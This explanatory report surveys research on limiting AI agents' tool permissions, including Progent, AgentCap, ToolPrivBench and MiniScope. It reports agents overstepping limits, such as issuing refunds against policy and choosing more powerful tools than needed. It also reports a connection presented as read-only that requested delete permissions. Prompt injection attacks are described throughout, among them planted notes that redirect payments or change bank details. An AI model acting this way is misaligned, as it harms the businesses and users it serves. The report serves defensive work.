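One of the policy scenarios suggests that a rule about how to use a tool can matter more than the number of tools. The company's policy allowed a refund only after the customer had declined an extension and then a credit. With all the tools and no enforced rule, the agent issued the refund too early in 9 of 30 runs. Software that blocked the refund until the agent had taken the earlier steps reduced this to zero, both with all the tools and with Skilder. With this block in place, the agent passed 27 of 30 runs with all the tools and 24 with Skilder.

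Stettler and colleagues warn that they tested a simulated authorisation layer rather than the live product. The business tools also returned made-up data. A real installation could have faults, or ways around the limits, that the simulation lacks.

### Leaving powerful tools in place

If an owner leaves powerful tools available, many agents use them even where weaker ones would suffice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that in tests on 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

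Showing agents how powerful each tool is might help. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this on eight models in October 2026 in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, using ToolPrivBench, a benchmark with 544 scenarios. They also describe FORTIS, a 2026 benchmark that measures how agents choose skills and tools with more privilege than they need, across five privilege levels hidden from the agent.

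Each ToolPrivBench scenario gives the agent three standard tools and three that are more powerful, and any of the six can do the job. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works, so an agent that retries never needs a more powerful tool.

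In some runs, Parkinson and colleagues added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In others, they told the agent to use the minimum permissions and to retry at the same level after a failure. A third set of runs combined the two. The table shows how often the five larger models used a powerful tool at any point:

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
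| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Labels alone often only delayed the use of a powerful tool. With Qwen3.5-397B, they cut the share of scenarios in which the agent used one before trying every standard tool from 38.4% to 19.1%. But in many of the remaining cases, the agent used a powerful tool after all three standard tools returned errors. The instruction gave better results than the labels on all five models, perhaps because it told the agent to retry.

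The agents responded to the privilege information in the labels. Labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time instead didn't reduce early use of powerful tools on any of the eight models. A supplier could therefore abuse the labels by marking its own database tool "read, cost 1/10" to steer agents towards it, so Parkinson and colleagues want labels to come from a trusted source.

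When an owner relies on an agent's judgement, the outcome depends heavily on the choice of model. Even with both kinds of help, Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool in more than half of the scenarios. If the owner withheld those tools, no model could use them.

In principle, giving an agent fewer tools would not reduce the number of tasks it completes, because the standard tools always work on the second try, but an agent may give up before then. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. It completed only 19.9% of scenarios without help and 32.0% with the instruction. The owner of a payroll database might well prefer an agent that stops and reports errors to one that forces the change through.

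### Limits that follow the task

Software can also narrow an agent's access as it works. AgenTRIM, a 2026 system that Parkinson and colleagues mention, restricts which tools the agent can see at each step. Such a system could hide the refund tool while the complaints agent reads its inbox.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also restricts what an agent can do with each tool. A language model turns the user's request into rules about tools and their inputs, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice, and proposes changes to the rules as the agent learns more. A separate program checks whether each change would allow anything new. Changes that only narrow the agent's access take effect immediately, while changes that widen it need approval. In AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

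Shi and colleagues first released Progent in April 2025 and tested it on two prompt injection benchmarks. Their May 2026 version reports that 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. In both tests, they automatically approved every widening of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user.

They also tested a simpler defence, in which a model picked the tools for a task beforehand and the software removed the rest. This let through more attacks than Progent and completed fewer tasks, because it could only allow or block a whole tool. A reviewer who works from a list of tool names can also only approve or reject each tool as a whole.

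However, narrow rules can block legitimate work. Shi and colleagues found that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. But when Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent on a later version of AgentDojo, agents under attack completed 59.6% of their tasks, compared with 73.6% with no defence and 74.9% with AgentCap. Attacks succeeded about 5% of the time against both Progent and AgentCap.

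Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built AgentCap, so they have a stake in the comparison, but their explanation is plausible. Progent's rules often permitted only inputs that the model could predict from the request, and it could not predict an account number that the agent had yet to look up. AgentCap instead allows a payment to any recipient who appears in a trusted source.

### Drafting the smallest set

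Most people would find it easier to correct a draft list of permissions than to write one. AuthBench, another 2026 benchmark that Parkinson and colleagues describe, tests whether models can draft a list of only the permissions a task needs.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether models could find the smallest set of permissions that allows an agent's planned calls, using ten real applications such as Gmail and Slack. Each model received the planned calls and a list of which permissions allow which calls. Three commercial models, including GPT-5, found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, while two open models found it 20–34% of the time. Newer models may do better.

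The commercial models mostly erred by asking for too many permissions. In tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's drafts allowed 1.12 times as many functions as necessary, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's allowed 1.47 times as many. For a task that needs 30 functions, that means about 4 and 14 extra functions, respectively. A reviewer might easily overlook these because excess permissions don't cause errors, whereas missing ones soon do.

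MiniScope calculates the smallest set instead of asking a model. Each permission v has a cost, which is the number of functions it allows, and xᵥ is 1 if the agent gets the permission and 0 if it doesn't. The software has to

minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

while making sure that at least one granted permission covers each planned call. Choosing the narrowest permission for each call doesn't always achieve this. Suppose one permission covers reading events at a cost of 6, another covers listing calendars at a cost of 5, and a third covers both at a cost of 8. The third is better than the first two together, which cost 11.

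MiniScope then asks the user to approve any permission the agent doesn't already have. Zhu and colleagues also used MiniScope to check the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested when users connected other services, and found six cases of excessive permissions. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permissions that covered 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions let ChatGPT change and delete email, although it presented the connection as read-only.

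The calculation doesn't replace a reviewer's judgement. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task can have two minimal permissions, neither of which contains the other. An agent might be able to do its job with either read-only access to a whole mailbox or full access to a single folder, and somebody has to decide which is less risky.

MiniScope also takes the agent's plan as given. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete the email afterwards. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, the smallest set of permissions for that plan will include deleting email. The user has to notice that a reply shouldn't require that permission.

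### Who set the limits

Researchers or software set most of the limits in these tests. Alhindi took them from the benchmark's own solutions, and Stettler and colleagues wrote the roles for their simulated company. MiniScope asks users for approval, but Zhu and colleagues tested this with simulated users, who had to confirm between 18% and 60% of three months of Gmail requests. The results therefore show how much a good set of tools can help once somebody has chosen it. People often grant access that a task doesn't need, so a real reviewer's results would probably fall between those of the restricted and unrestricted agents.

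The AgentCap test comes closer to a person's review before the task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a policy for each area of work, such as banking or travel, and didn't change it after testing began. With GPT-5.4, these policies stopped every AgentDojo attack but lowered task completion by 7.2 percentage points when there was no attack. However, the two are security researchers who had read the task descriptions beforehand, advantages a shop owner usually lacks.

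Only the Progent study included a human reviewer. In one version of the test, a person reviewed the initial rules and every proposal to widen them, and removed anything unsuitable. Attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, compared with 1.0% when the software approved everything. Progent's rules already stopped nearly all the attacks without a reviewer, so human review could lower the rate by at most one percentage point. A reviewer could make more difference if the initial rules were poor, but we can't tell from this test how much.

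### What permitted tools still allow

Every successful attack on Alhindi's restricted agent used only functions that the user's task needed. About half used the function for sending money, which the agent needed to pay a bill, and named the attacker as the recipient.

Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. Of the 248 attacks that worked without tool limits, 67 (27%) still worked with them. An attacker who fully controls the agent can therefore do considerable harm even when the agent has an ideal set of tools.

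An agent can also misuse a permitted tool without any attacker. In one of Stettler and colleagues' scenarios, a customer demanded a $1,200 refund, and the agent should have referred the request to someone else. With all the tools and no limit, the agent paid a refund in 54 of 60 runs. With Skilder, which capped refunds at $500, no larger payment went through, but in nine runs the agent still paid $500, an amount nobody had asked for.

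Some attacks need no tool. Planted text might lead an agent to recommend a dishonest supplier, and there would be no tool call for the software to block. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that attacks aimed only at the agent's written answer were among those AgentCap failed to stop.

Narrowing what an agent reads can prevent some of the attacks that remain. Alhindi built a team of five agents to process suppliers' invoices. One read email, while others checked records, approved payments and sent them. No single agent broke Meta's Rule of Two, but they passed text to one another. When a planted note contained a request to change a supplier's bank details, the team changed them in 7 of 40 runs.

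Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent and no bank details changed.

This works for invoices because they have predictable fields, but the complaints agent has to read whatever customers write. For such cases, Alhindi suggests removing access to private data or the power to act from any agent that untrusted text can reach.
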